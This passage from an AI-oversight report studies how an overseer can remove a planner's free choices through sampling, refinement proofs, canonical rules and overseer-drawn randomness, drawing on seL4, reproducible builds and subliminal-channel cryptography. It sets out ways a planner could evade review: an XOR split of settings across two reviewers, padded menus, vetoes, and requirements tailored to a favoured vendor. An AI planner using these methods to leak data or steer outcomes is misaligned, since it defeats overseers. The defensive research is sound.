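For outright violations, sampling compares well with reviewing everything. Suppose one step at the lowest level is dangerous. Going by the rates in Anthropic's tests, a tired overseer who reviews all 155 steps catches it about 5% of the time. An overseer who samples a fifth of the steps and stays fresh catches it about 0.20 × 0.17 = 3.4% of the time, for a fifth of the work. If the overseer used the time saved to spend fifteen minutes on each sampled step, and this raised their success rate on those steps above 25%, sampling would catch the dangerous step more often than full review. Both 5% and 3.4% are low, and reviewers of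 plans might do better than testers of commands, but the comparison suggests that reviewing every step is not necessarily safer than sampling.

Sampling is much less useful for checking residual choices. If the ten settings that carry the diagnoses are among the 155 steps, a one-fifth sample will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The reviewer will then see that the calendar opens in week view, which is acceptable. Fifteen minutes would be enough to look at the other options too, but a single choice among equally good options reveals very little.

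### Can a machine check each level instead?

A computer can compare two levels of a plan without tiring if someone has written both in a formal language. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* provides a method for systems in which several programs run at once. A security policy states which programs may send information to which others. Each step of the detailed version must either change nothing that any program can observe or match a particular step of the abstract version, taken by the same program and with the same effect on what the others can observe. If every step meets this condition and the abstract version obeys the policy, the detailed version does too.

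Matching individual steps catches leaks that comparing results would miss. In one example, the system counts attempts to send messages to each program. A faulty version raises the count before checking whether the sender has permission, then lowers it if the sender has none. The final count is correct, so comparing the states before and after shows no difference. But the recipient can see the count change and learn that the sender tried to reach it. The step that raises the count is observable and matches nothing in the abstract version, so the faulty version fails the matching check.

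The researchers applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that keep programs apart on shared hardware. They found two covert channels (ways to pass information that the policy forbids), both of which earlier work had reported in the single-core version.

One of them involves message queues. Suppose program A may send messages to program B, but B may send nothing back. If B's queue is full, A receives an error. B decides when to read its messages, so it can keep the queue full or make room in it, which gives A one bit of information each time A tries to send a message. The other channel arises because the standard doesn't require a check that a program owns the port it uses, so a program can guess the number of another program's port and interfere with it.

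Telling the sender that a queue is full is a sensible feature, and a reviewer who asked only whether it was acceptable would probably have approved it. The port problem needed only an ownership check, but fixing the leak means losing this feature. The corrected system silently discards messages when the queue is full, so A can no longer tell whether B received them.

The extra work for security was small. For ARINC 653, the security-specific part of the proof took 48 lines, compared with 848 for the main proof that the detailed version matches the abstract one. For the other system the researchers verified, a sealed-bid auction, the figures were 46 and 620. The two verifications took four weeks and three weeks.

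These figures apply only if someone is already writing a proof of this kind, which is the part that takes the most work. The detailed description of the ARINC 653 mechanism was 260 lines long, and the proof was more than three times that length. The researchers also had to translate the standard into their formal language by hand. An overseer would need to do the same for a plan to move five clinics to new software, and much of that plan concerns people and contracts.

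The method also doesn't make the remaining choices safe. Like Roscoe's rule, it forbids the abstract version from leaving open any choice whose result the other programs can observe, so the overseer would have to decide the ten settings first. It doesn't cover timing either, and like Morgan's rule, it does nothing to prevent steering.

Machine checking is therefore most useful after the overseer has removed the observable choices by other means. It can then confirm that the planner hasn't introduced new ones, apart from choices of timing, while filling in the details.

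### Do approved parts make a safe whole?

With 155 steps to review, an overseer will want to divide the work, perhaps by giving each branch to a different reviewer. *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes* (Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, 2002) shows why this is risky even if every reviewer applies a strict mathematical test correctly.

The test requires that if an observer couldn't tell two courses of events apart under the abstract description, then everything the observer might see in the detailed version must be equally likely under both. This rules out slightly unreliable signals, which a test based only on what is possible would miss.

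If the second level passes the test against the first and the third passes it against the second, then the third also passes against the first. A reviewer therefore needs to compare each level only with the one directly above it.

Approving every level of detail can fail when reviewers check neighbouring parts separately. Santen and colleagues describe a message service whose specification lets an observer learn only the length of each message. The specification also has the service pass a placeholder, always 0, to a neighbouring component. In the detailed version, the service encrypts each message with a random key, shows the observer only the encrypted text, and passes the key to the neighbouring component in place of the 0. This substitution is valid because developers may represent the placeholder however they like. The service passes the test when checked alone, but the neighbouring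 component shows the observer whatever it receives. This was harmless when it received a 0, but now the observer gets the key and can read every message.

A planner could do the same to the clinics. Suppose the text reminders have ten on/off settings of their own, which the vendor can also read and a different person reviews. The planner chooses each reminder setting by coin toss. It then gives the matching calendar setting the same value if the corresponding patient doesn't have the diagnosis, and the opposite value if they do.

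| Reminder setting | Patient has the diagnosis | Calendar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Off |
| Off | Yes | On |
| On | No | On |
| On | Yes | Off |

Each reminder setting is random, with an even chance of being on or off. Each calendar setting is also on half the time, whether or not the patient has the diagnosis. Neither reviewer could find a connection between their own ten settings and the patient records, however long they looked. The vendor sees both lists and knows that a patient has the diagnosis if that patient's two settings differ.

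Santen and colleagues also identify the extra condition that makes separate checking safe. Roughly, what an observer sees through the neighbouring component must not help them distinguish events that the specification was meant to keep indistinguishable. A reviewer who sees only one branch can't check this, because it requires knowledge of the neighbour. The proofs for ARINC 653 do treat each processor separately, but the researchers first had to write down which assumptions about the other processors each proof could use, and then prove that those assumptions held.

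In the clinic example, the overseer could ask one person to review everything the vendor will be able to see, across all branches. That reviewer would have all twenty settings, but would notice the leak only if they also had the ten diagnoses and thought to check where the two lists differ.

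## Can a fixed rule make the remaining choices?

Re-approval still lets the planner choose among acceptable options. A canonical rule removes that choice with a published ordering of the options and an instruction to take the first acceptable one. For example, the rule could be "the cheapest qualified vendor, or the first alphabetically if prices tie".

### How a canonical rule works

The overseer publishes the rule before the planner writes the plan. After approving the plan, the overseer lists the options that satisfy it, puts them in the published order and takes the first. Anyone with the same list can repeat the exercise and should get the same answer. For the clinics, the rules might be:

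| Residual choice | Canonical rule | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Lowest price over five years, then alphabetical | 0 |
| Hosting region | Nearest to the largest clinic | 0 |
| Order of the clinics | Alphabetical | 0 |
| Ten settings | All off | 0 |

The approved plan now has one completion instead of 3,932,160. This stops leaks because the rule's selection depends only on the menu. If the menu is the same whatever the patients' diagnoses are, the selection is the same too, so someone at the vendor who sees it learns nothing about the diagnoses. The planner's preferences don't affect what the rule selects from a given menu either. A planner that favours vendor C gets vendor C only if C is the cheapest.

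The rule also makes departures easy to detect. A ban on settings that depend on patient records is hard to enforce, but if the rule requires all ten settings to be off, any setting that is on breaches it, whatever the reason.

These guarantees depend on which options are listed. If the planner compiles the list of vendors and leaves out the two cheapest, a rule to pick the cheapest will select the third cheapest. The rule also must not use secret information. "Start with the clinic that has the most diabetic patients" selects one clinic, but following it reveals to everyone which clinic has the most diabetic patients. The rules must also cover everything an observer can see. If they don't fix the second at which a Monday task starts, the planner still has the 16.4 bits of choice calculated earlier.

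### Encryption with only one valid output

Cryptographers have proved a version of this guarantee. Many encryption schemes mix random bits into each message, so encrypting the same text twice gives two different outputs, both of which the receiver can decrypt. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who replaces the encryption program with a doctored one. The doctored program has access to the user's key and is designed to leak it to the attacker, but its outputs must still decrypt correctly or the user would notice.

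A doctored program can hide the user's key in its random choices. Some schemes, for example, start each message with 128 random bits. The program can replace these with the user's key, encrypted so that only the attacker can read it, and the result still looks random to everyone else. Bellare and colleagues also describe a more general attack that slightly biases the outputs in a way only the attacker can detect. They conclude that all schemes that use randomness and keep no record of earlier messages are vulnerable.

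Their defence is a scheme with unique ciphertexts. For each key, message and position in the conversation, only one output decrypts correctly. A doctored program whose outputs all decrypt must therefore produce exactly what the honest program would have produced, so it can't use them to leak anything to the attacker. The proof doesn't rely on the scheme's ordinary secrecy, which would be no help against a program that already has the key. A canonical rule likewise doesn't depend on secrecy, so it works even if the planner can read every patient record.

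The drawback is that both sides have to keep count of their messages. Without randomness or a count, identical messages would produce identical outputs, and an eavesdropper could see the repetition.

The result covers only the encrypted text. A doctored program could still send the key by varying the timing of its outputs, or through random numbers that other parts of the protocol use. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) argue in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* that the analysis also makes an assumption that looks harmless but severely restricts the attacker, and that weakening it even slightly makes a critical difference.

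The theorem requires every output to decrypt, and the equivalent for a plan is that the planner never breaks the rule. A planner that follows the rule 999 times out of 1,000 could use the one exception to send a message, so someone has to check every case, or at least a sample the planner can't predict.

### What it took to remove free choice from seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-documented case of removing free choice from a working system. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions that run separate programs, and a policy sets which partitions may send information to which others. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce such a policy.

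The seL4 researchers proved the property for a shorter abstract specification and carried it to the code by refinement. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code directly. But the method works only if programs can't observe the result of any choice the specification leaves open, and seL4's specification left open several choices whose results they could observe. In each case, the specification allowed several results, but the code's result depended on a part of memory that the specification didn't mention. The choice looked free only because the specification omitted this information. The researchers had to add the missing detail each time and then repair the earlier proofs.

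Of the project's roughly 51 person-months, the security proofs took about 26, making the specification more deterministic took 23, and a new scheduler took two. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, a progress report from the previous year, states that the team had proved confidentiality for 98% of the specification's functions in under 15 person-months. The remaining functions, which had free choices, were the difficult ones. Trustworthy Systems' project history, *Verified information flow security*, adds that writing a separate deterministic version by hand would have duplicated about 98% of the specification. The team instead made the existing specification extensible.

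The work also exposed ways to leak information, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program needs a token, called a capability, to use an object such as a message channel, and the kernel deletes the object when its last token disappears. A partition that gave up its token could therefore learn from the kernel's behaviour whether another partition still had one, which nobody had explicitly considered before. The researchers prevented this leak by requiring a spare copy of each shared token in a place no partition can reach, so the last token never disappears.

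They also found that the kernel doesn't keep one partition's interrupts (signals from devices such as a keyboard) separate from another's. They banned interrupts, so programs now have to keep checking each device's status.

The scheduler also needed a canonical rule, because the original scheduler leaked information through its choice of which program to run next. The new one gives each partition a fixed slot in a repeating timetable, so nothing a partition does can change which partition runs next.

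Murray and colleagues didn't have to remove every free choice. The specification leaves open how the kernel assigns certain internal numbers, because they are never visible to any program. An overseer worried only about leaks could similarly leave out rules for details that no outsider can observe.

The proof doesn't cover timing. If a partition requests a service from the kernel just before its slot ends, the kernel may finish the request before it switches, so the next partition starts late. The length of the delay can carry a message. Partitions that share a cache, the fast memory beside the processor, can also affect each other's speed. There are ways to reduce both effects, such as refusing requests near the end of a slot, but they lower performance. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and it doesn't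 apply if devices can write directly to memory.

### Reproducible software builds

seL4 is a small program with a team of specialists. Reproducible builds apply the same idea to tens of thousands of programs maintained by many different people.

A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file that a computer runs. The same source code can produce many valid binaries because the compiler might, for example, record the time of day or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. As Lamb (2026) points out, anyone can inspect open source code for malicious flaws, but almost everyone receives the software as a binary, and an attacker can insert malicious code during compilation. If honest builds differ from one another, a difference from the official binary doesn't suggest tampering.

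A reproducible build always produces the same binary from the same source code, down to the last byte. In *Free software activities in October 2025*, Lamb explains that this lets several independent parties agree on whether someone has compromised a build. They each compile the source code and compare the results.

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, shows how far this can go. In one count by Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates the work, 36,485 packages in Debian's next release (95.4%) produced identical results each time they were built on ordinary PC processors. Another 1,256 (3.3%) gave differing results, and most of the rest failed to build. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering the branch that becomes the next release, according to *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible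 Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026).

Debian took more than a decade to reach this level of reproducibility. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) dates the first Debian meeting on the subject to 2013. Maintaining the result takes continual work, and in July 2026 alone, Lamb submitted more than eleven patches for individual packages.

A matching rebuild shows that the binary came from the published source code, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless. Similarly, correctly applying a canonical rule to a bad plan still gives a bad result.

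### Checking that an option really comes first

Sorting eight vendors by price is easy, but finding the first acceptable option can be much harder. Suppose a group of twenty clinics wants the alphabetically first migration order that satisfies a long list of staffing constraints. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so unless the constraints allow a shortcut, a computer testing a million a second could take 77,000 years to try them all.

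If the overseer can't repeat the search, the planner can skip acceptable options and claim that a later one came first. If it can choose undetected among the first 1,024 acceptable orders, it has ten bits of choice, as many as it had with the ten settings.

A challenger can easily refute a false claim by producing one acceptable order that comes earlier, which the overseer then only has to check. But if nobody produces one, there may be none, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Suppose the planner skipped a single acceptable order among 32,768 earlier candidates. A challenger who tests 1,000 of those candidates at random has about a 3% chance of finding it.

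People may not check whether a rule was followed, even when checking is simple. Many encryption systems rely on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve, which a standards body picks for everyone to use. In 2005, a German consortium called Brainpool published a set of curves and the search procedure that had supposedly produced them. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, ran the procedure and found that it produced none of the published curves smaller than 512 bits, the largest size. For four of the curves, anyone could have found the discrepancy by comparing two published numbers. A later Brainpool document gives a slightly different procedure that does produce the curves, but Bernstein and colleagues found no mention of the error in Brainpool's documents or on its website. They suggest that perhaps nobody had ever tried to verify the curves.

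An overseer can avoid a long search by defining the answer as the output of a particular program. The rule could be "run this scheduling program on this list of constraints and use the order it returns". That order doesn't have to be the alphabetically first one, as long as it is acceptable and everyone who runs the program gets the same result. Similarly, in reproducible builds, the correct binary is whatever the specified tools produce.

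The overseer also needs someone to rerun the program. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a server that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to rebuild them. With a challenger like this, the absence of a reported mismatch is more informative, because people know that someone has done the check.

### Who writes the rule?

With a canonical rule, the planner no longer chooses the option, but someone else chooses the rule. Bernstein and colleagues tried to measure how much freedom the choice of rule leaves. They imagined a standards body that secretly knows how to break a small fraction of elliptic curves and wants the public to adopt one of those curves. People would ask where the curve came from, so the body has to present a rule that seems to leave it no choice.

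Some bodies start from a natural constant, such as π, and scramble its digits with a standard function until the result gives an acceptable curve. Although nobody chose the digits of π, someone chose the constant, the scrambling function, how many digits to use and how to move on to the next attempt, so the rule is less impartial than it looks. Each of these decisions has several defensible options. The researchers allowed only 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten scrambling functions and a few options for each remaining detail. They still identified millions of plausible procedures, and ran about a million of them in a few hours on a computer cluster.

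They looked for curves with the string BADA55 in a coefficient, as a stand-in for a real weakness. The string appears by chance about once in 136,000 tries, and several of the procedures produced a curve with it. They then wrote up one of these procedures, which starts from the cosine of 1, as if it were a serious proposal. It reads like a tidier version of Brainpool's procedure, with a sensible justification for every step.

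How much freedom the author has depends on the kind of rule:

| How the author justifies the curve | Alternatives available to the author | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from a random starting number | Over 4 billion | 32 or more |
| It comes from a natural constant | About 1 million tried | 20 |
| It is the smallest acceptable curve | 294,912 | 18.2 |
| It is the fastest acceptable curve | Fewer than 960 | Under 10 |

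When the rule starts from a random number, the author's control over the resulting curve is limited only by how many numbers the author has the computing power to try. Finding a curve with a one-in-four-billion property took less than seven hours on 41 graphics cards. The "fastest curve" rule is the most restrictive because other people can measure speed and object if a rival curve is faster. Bernstein and colleagues know of no proposal that leaves the author only one possible curve. They stress that they are not claiming anyone has sabotaged a real standard.

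Banning secret or random inputs doesn't solve the problem. One draft standard required a simple, deterministic procedure without such inputs, and a message to the standards group, *Curve25519 meets NUMS rigidity definition*, pointed out that the BADA55 curves would qualify. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, ranks rules by how many alternatives their authors could have searched. This seems more useful to an overseer, because a rule can be deterministic even if its author picked it from a million candidates.

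"Cheapest vendor" also leaves room for discretion. The price might cover one, three or five years, include or exclude training, include or exclude support, and allow or not allow for a sixth clinic. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of the rule. If each version ranked the eight vendors in an independent random order, the chance that a given vendor would come first in at least one version would be

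1 − (7/8)²⁴ ≈ 96%.

In practice the versions would agree much more often, because an expensive vendor tends to be expensive however one counts the cost. But the calculation shows why the planner shouldn't write or suggest the rule. Bernstein and colleagues found that people who see a single procedure usually notice only a few of the ways it could have differed, so an overseer who reads the planner's proposed rule probably won't see what the planner gained from it.

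If the rule stays the same for every plan, the person who writes it has less freedom, even if dishonest, than a planner that fills in each plan. Choosing one of 294,912 rules gives the writer 18.2 bits of choice in total, while filling in the details for forty clinic groups gives the planner about 876 bits. The overseer can reduce the writer's freedom further by fixing the rule before anyone knows which vendors will apply, or by adopting a rule that another organisation wrote for a different purpose.

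### Wording the plan to suit the rule

Publishing the rule before the planner writes the plan prevents anyone from tailoring the rule to that plan, but it also lets the planner write the plan so that the rule leads to particular choices.

Suppose the rule selects the cheapest qualified vendor, and the planner favours the third cheapest of the eight. The planner needs a requirement that its favourite meets and the two cheaper vendors don't, such as "has an office within fifty miles" or "has been in business for ten years". If each vendor has a one-half chance of meeting each reasonable-sounding requirement, and all these chances are independent, a requirement has a one in eight chance of working. With ten to choose from, the planner has about a 74% chance of finding at least one that works.

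Combining requirements makes even the most expensive vendor reachable. A pair of requirements selects it if it meets both and each of the other seven fails at least one. The probability of this is

(1/2)² × (3/4)⁷ ≈ 3.3%.

Twenty requirements form 190 pairs, so we would expect about six pairs to work. The overseer would see a plan with two sensible requirements and a correctly applied rule.

Most of the freedom in the curve study also came from the requirements that the curve has to meet, such as its security level or its mathematical form. There are 73,728 combinations of these requirements. The meaning of "smallest" and the order of the search multiply that number by only four, which gives 294,912 ways to justify the smallest acceptable curve.

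The planner can also use requirements to leak information without changing which vendor wins. Suppose there are ten requirements that all eight vendors meet, such as accepting payment by bank transfer. The planner can include or omit each one according to a patient's diagnosis, and any vendor that reads the list receives ten bits.

The overseer can prevent both problems by writing the requirements, or taking them from a standard list, before the planner starts. If the planner must draft them because it knows the subject better, it could do so before it has access to patient records or the vendor list. That prevents the leak and makes steering harder, although a well-informed planner may already know which vendors exist and roughly what they charge. Another approach is to keep the selection unpredictable until the overseer has approved the plan, for instance with a random hash, so that the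 planner can't work out which option its wording will produce.

### When the first option is a poor one

A rule that ignores quality will often select a mediocre option. If alphabetical order decides among eight vendors, the best one is chosen only one time in eight. This matters little when the options are nearly tied. But they usually differ in some ways that a knowledgeable and honest planner would have noticed, and an overseer who uses the rule gives up the benefit of that knowledge.

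In seL4, the fixed timetable wastes processor time. If a partition has nothing to do during its slot, the processor is idle, even if programs in other partitions are waiting. A more flexible scheduler could use that time, but its decisions would reveal which partitions were busy.

The overseer can make the rule account for quality by ranking vendors on a measurement, such as how many hours their systems were down last year. This works when outsiders can check the measurement, as they can with the speed of elliptic curves. If the ranking depends on a judgement of how easy the software is to use, whoever gives the scores can influence the result, so the rule achieves very little if the planner gives them.

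A fixed rule also makes the same choice each time, so a fault in that choice affects everyone who uses the rule. The hidden software fault in the earlier example affects one in 256 combinations of vendor, region and three of the settings. If forty clinic groups apply the same rule to the same options and the fault is unrelated to the rule, there is a 0.4% chance that all forty have the fault; otherwise none do. If each group chose separately at random, there would be a 14% chance that at least one had the fault, but it would almost never affect more than a few. The expected number of affected groups is the same either way, so the overseer has to decide whether a small chance of failure everywhere is worse than a larger chance of failure in one or two places. The fault becomes more likely under a fixed rule if someone at the vendor knows the rule, because they can put the fault in the configuration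 it selects.

Even without a fault, all forty groups would end up with the same vendor. The contracts would be as concentrated as if the planner had favoured that firm, though nobody had steered them.

Finally, some plans rely on a choice being unpredictable. The clinics that add a number between −5 and 5 to their published waiting lists can't use a canonical rule to pick it. Anyone who read the rule could work out the number, subtract it, and recover the exact figure.

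## What is gained if the overseer supplies the randomness?

Like a canonical rule, a random draw takes the choice away from the planner, but nobody can predict the result of a draw. The clinics could therefore use one to pick the number they add to their published waiting lists, which no published rule could pick safely. The method comes from cryptography, where researchers in the 1980s wanted to stop monitoring equipment from sending secret messages.

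### Hidden messages in treaty monitoring

Simmons found the problem in 1983 while studying how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Suppose a country lets a rival install instruments on its territory. The rival wants proof that each report came from its instruments, so the instruments encrypt their reports with a key that the host doesn't have. The host wants to be sure that the reports contain only measurements, so it gets a second key that can decrypt reports but not create them, and it reads each report before forwarding it.

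In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains how the instruments can still pass on a secret. In his simplest example, every report has two valid encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. The instruments send one version to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A receiver who knows how to produce both versions can tell which one arrived, while the host finds exactly the report it expected. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, which in the terms used here is a leak through a menu of two options.

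In the 1983 version, each hidden bit used up a bit that would otherwise have protected the report against forgery. With digital signatures, hiding a message no longer reduced that protection. In two signature schemes of the time, a signed message was about three times as long as the message itself. One third carried the message, another authenticated it, and the last did neither because the signer filled it with a random number. Simmons showed that the signer could replace the random number with a hidden message as long as the visible one, readable only by someone who knew the signer's secret key. Another researcher broke one of the two schemes shortly afterwards, but this didn't affect the general point.

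### Desmedt's remedy

Simmons had illustrated the problem with two prisoners whose letters pass through a warden. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed an active warden, who takes part in producing the messages as well as reading them. To sign a message, the sender and the warden create the random number together:

1. The sender picks a number and gives the warden the message and an encrypted copy of the number. The warden can't read the number yet, but the sender can no longer change it.
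2. The warden picks a truly random number and gives it to the sender.
3. The sender multiplies the two numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, and signs the message with the result. The sender then reveals the original number and the key that decrypts it.
4. The warden checks that the sender used the right result. If so, the warden forwards the signed message, and if not, the warden stops the protocol.

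Parts of the signature are valid with either a plus or a minus sign, so the sender could hide a few bits in the choice of sign. The warden therefore sets those signs at random before forwarding the message.

An example with smaller numbers shows why this works. Suppose the sender and the warden each pick a number from 0 to 7, add the two, and keep the remainder after dividing by 8. If the sender picks 5, the result is 0 when the warden picks 3, 1 when the warden picks 4, and so on. Each result has a one in eight chance whatever the sender picked, as long as the sender had to pick first.

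The sender can still communicate by making the protocol stop. Desmedt discusses this for a related protocol in which the sender answers questions to prove that a message is genuine. The sender can transmit one bit by deliberately failing a check, since the receiver sees whether the protocol finished. But the bit isn't hidden from the warden, who can have the sender arrested. The receiver also can't rely on it, because the protocol stops if someone else injects a fake message and can't answer the questions.

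The sender could also hide information in the public key that others use to check the signatures. The key stays the same across messages, so it can't carry much. Joint random choice can protect one part of the key, but Desmedt calls the fix for the rest complicated. The protocol doesn't cover timing, which needs a separate remedy.

### Drawing the details of a plan

An overseer can use the same method for plans. This report assumes that the overseer is trustworthy, so the planner doesn't need to contribute a random number. It commits to a menu instead:

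1. The planner submits a numbered menu for each residual choice and can't change it afterwards.
2. The overseer checks every option, removes any that are unacceptable, and merges duplicates.
3. The overseer draws random bits, which select one option from each menu.
4. The selected options become part of the approved plan, and the planner must carry them out.

For the clinics, three coin tosses select the vendor, two select the region, and ten fix the settings. The order of the clinics takes seven tosses, which give a number from 0 to 127. There are only 120 possible orders, so the overseer repeats these seven tosses if the number is 120 or more. Twenty-two tosses are usually enough for the whole plan.

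The overseer's coin tosses don't depend on the patients' diagnoses or on what the planner wants, so a planner that favours vendor C gets it in about five of forty contracts instead of all forty. Cheating is also easy to prove, unlike when the plan only tells the planner to draw lots. If the overseer has a record of the tosses and they selected vendor F, a contract with vendor C is a violation.

The draw protects only what differs between the options. Suppose the planner drafts eight offer letters, one for each vendor, and lists the same ten requirements in each. If their order encodes the diagnoses, the winning vendor receives the message whichever letter the draw selects. Standard wording prevents this, as it does with a canonical rule. The overseer should also show vendors only the selected option, because the planner could encode a message in its choice of which options to include.

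### Why the order of the steps matters

If the overseer generates the random bits before the planner numbers the vendors, the planner can give the winning number to the vendor it favours. It can do the same if it can predict the bits, for example because the overseer generates them from the date.

Sometimes nobody fully trusts the overseer either, as when losing vendors suspect that the overseer might have faked the coin tosses. Two people can then each commit to a number and combine the numbers as the sender and warden do. The result is random if at least one of them picked at random. However, whoever reveals their number last learns the result first and can refuse to continue if they dislike it.

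Desmedt found that it also matters who commits first. In one part of his protocol, the receiver and the warden jointly choose the random questions that the sender must answer. If the warden commits first and the receiver can break the encryption, the receiver can use the questions to send hidden messages. If the receiver commits first and the warden can break the encryption, the warden can forge messages from the sender.

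### Why the overseer should restrict redraws

After the draw, the planner may report that the selected vendor has withdrawn. This could be true, but if the overseer always believes it, the planner has a veto. Suppose the planner can use one veto per plan, and the overseer then removes the rejected vendor and draws from the remaining seven. The favoured vendor's chance of winning doubles:

1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4.

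Each further veto adds another eighth.

A veto is visible, as is stopping Desmedt's protocol. To double its favourite vendor's chance of winning, the planner has to reject the first vendor drawn in seven plans out of eight, which would stand out in a log. If the overseer published a complete random ranking of the vendors, the planner could use its veto only when its favourite came second. That would happen in one plan out of eight, and the favourite would still win a quarter of the contracts. The overseer should therefore draw a replacement only when one is needed, after asking the rejected vendor directly whether it has withdrawn.

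Vetoes are a slow way to leak information. To get all ten settings to match the diagnoses, the planner would need about a thousand draws on average.

The overseer may also be tempted to redraw after seeing a result they dislike. An unacceptable result should never have been among the options, and the overseer can remove it and record why. But redrawing because a result is disappointing lets someone's preferences influence the selection again, and the planner may have argued for those preferences.

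### How the planner can pad the menu

The planner can raise its favourite's chances by listing it several times. Suppose vendor C has one of the eight options on the menu, a basic contract, and the planner adds four variants of it, such as a longer term or extra training. Vendor C now has five of twelve options, so its chance of winning rises from 1/8 (12.5%) to 5/12 (41.7%). The overseer can't detect this by checking each option separately, because all twelve are acceptable.

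The overseer can draw the vendor first and then one of that vendor's variants, which brings vendor C's chance back to 12.5%. This requires the overseer to decide which options belong together. Two brands owned by the same company might count as one vendor or two, and the planner could benefit from either answer.

Leaving options out has a similar effect. If the planner lists only four of the eight vendors, its favourite's chance of being drawn rises from 12.5% to 25%. If it also lists five versions of that favourite, the menu has eight options and the chance rises to 5/8 (62.5%). A two-stage draw would reduce this to 25%, but getting back to 12.5% requires an independent list of vendors.

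### How often a harmful option comes up

The hidden software fault in the earlier example requires one particular vendor, one region and three settings, so a fair draw selects it with probability 1/256. If an overseer draws the details of 100 plans independently, the probability that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 32%.

On average, 0.4 of the 100 plans would have the fault, compared with all 100 under a steering planner.

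The draw limits how often harm occurs, but it doesn't make any particular plan safe. If a single plan could do serious damage, a 1 in 256 chance of drawing it may be too high, and the overseer would have to find that plan and remove it from the menu.

Padding also makes the fault more likely. If the faulty vendor has five of the twelve entries, and all five have the fault, the probability rises to 5/12 × 1/4 × 1/8, or about 1.3%. Over 100 plans, the chance of at least one fault is about 73%.

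A random draw, like a canonical rule, gives up an honest planner's knowledge of which option is best. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a designer delegates to an AI system that may or may not share the designer's goals. Neither type of system can exploit randomness that is independent of its choices, but the designer gains nothing by breaking ties at random, because for any design that does so, another with a fixed tie-break does at least as well in both the best and the worst case. The paper compares randomising to weakening the system's capabilities. The model doesn't include an outsider trying to read a message in the choices, so its results have little bearing on leaks.

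### Why the planner shouldn't make its own draw

An overseer might ask the planner to pick an option at random, but even an honest language model is bad at this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that the training that makes models helpful and safe also makes them less random and easier to beat in games such as rock paper scissors.

*Do Language Models Mix* (2026) measured the effect of external randomness in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A simulated opponent studied half of a model's choices and then played against the other half. Against six recent models, the opponent gained between 15.9% and 56.2% over what it would earn if both sides played optimally. When the models had access to an external source of randomness, the opponent's gain fell to between −1.5% and 13.7%.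 For Claude Haiku 5.5, it fell from 25.8% to −1.5%. The analysis is exploratory because the paper's author chose it after reading the models' replies, but all six models improved.

A planner that steers deliberately is a harder case, because it can make any choice and call it random. The overseer would have no record of coin tosses to compare with the result.

### What if nobody can list the menu?

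Eight vendors are easy to list, but a planner that writes software may have more acceptable programs to choose from than anyone could list. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving look for a way to make an AI system choose randomly in such cases.

A solution must stop the system from maximising a secret reward, or from using its outputs as a channel for hidden bits, without greatly reducing its visible reward, such as a score for correct code. The size of the channel is easier to work with mathematically, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the secret reward.

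One approach is an entropy bonus, which rewards the system during training for spreading its choices widely. Some training methods aim to produce each solution in proportion to its visible reward, and a system that did this perfectly would have no room for a hidden message. Pfau and Irving object that training usually can't reach this ideal, so its properties don't show that a real system is safe. A system that falls short can also earn the bonus with harmless variety. For example, it could add 40 bits of randomness by picking each of a program's twenty variable names at random from four options, yet still put the same security flaw in every program. As with menu padding, most of the variety would have nothing to do with what matters.

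Another approach uses a random hash function, which converts any solution into a random-looking string of k bits. The overseer accepts only solutions whose bits are all zero, so each solution has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing. With k = 20, about four of the clinics' 3,932,160 completions would pass, which would leave the planner about two bits of choice instead of 21.9. A computer could quickly find all the passing completions.

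Pfau and Irving reject this method for larger problems because nobody knows how to search efficiently for a solution that passes when k is large. A system could hide information in the spacing, comments and variable names of hundreds of lines of code, so k might have to be in the thousands. Even with k = 1,000, the system would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts to find a program that passes. A smaller k is practical, but it removes only about k bits of choice.

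### A game that punishes predictable choices

Pfau and Irving propose training the system, Alice, against an opponent, Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil". Alice then produces an output without seeing the test, and wins if the test doesn't label it evil. If the test does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the same test doesn't label evil.

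In the clinics example, Bob's test might flag any plan that uses vendor C. If Alice always picks vendor C, Bob can win every time by offering the same plan with vendor D. If she picks uniformly at random among the eight vendors, a test for any one of them catches her only one time in eight. If vendor C is visibly better than the others, Bob can't match her plan using another vendor, so she isn't penalized for choosing C.

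Pfau and Irving argue that if the players have unlimited computing power and each output either passes or fails the visible task, the game has only one equilibrium, i.e. one pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In it, Alice is equally likely to choose any output that passes. They conclude that at least half of her outputs would be good, which is all they aim for at first. This conclusion depends on their "symmetric solutions assumption" that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. The assumption would be true if every bad program were a good program with a subtle flaw that someone could remove.

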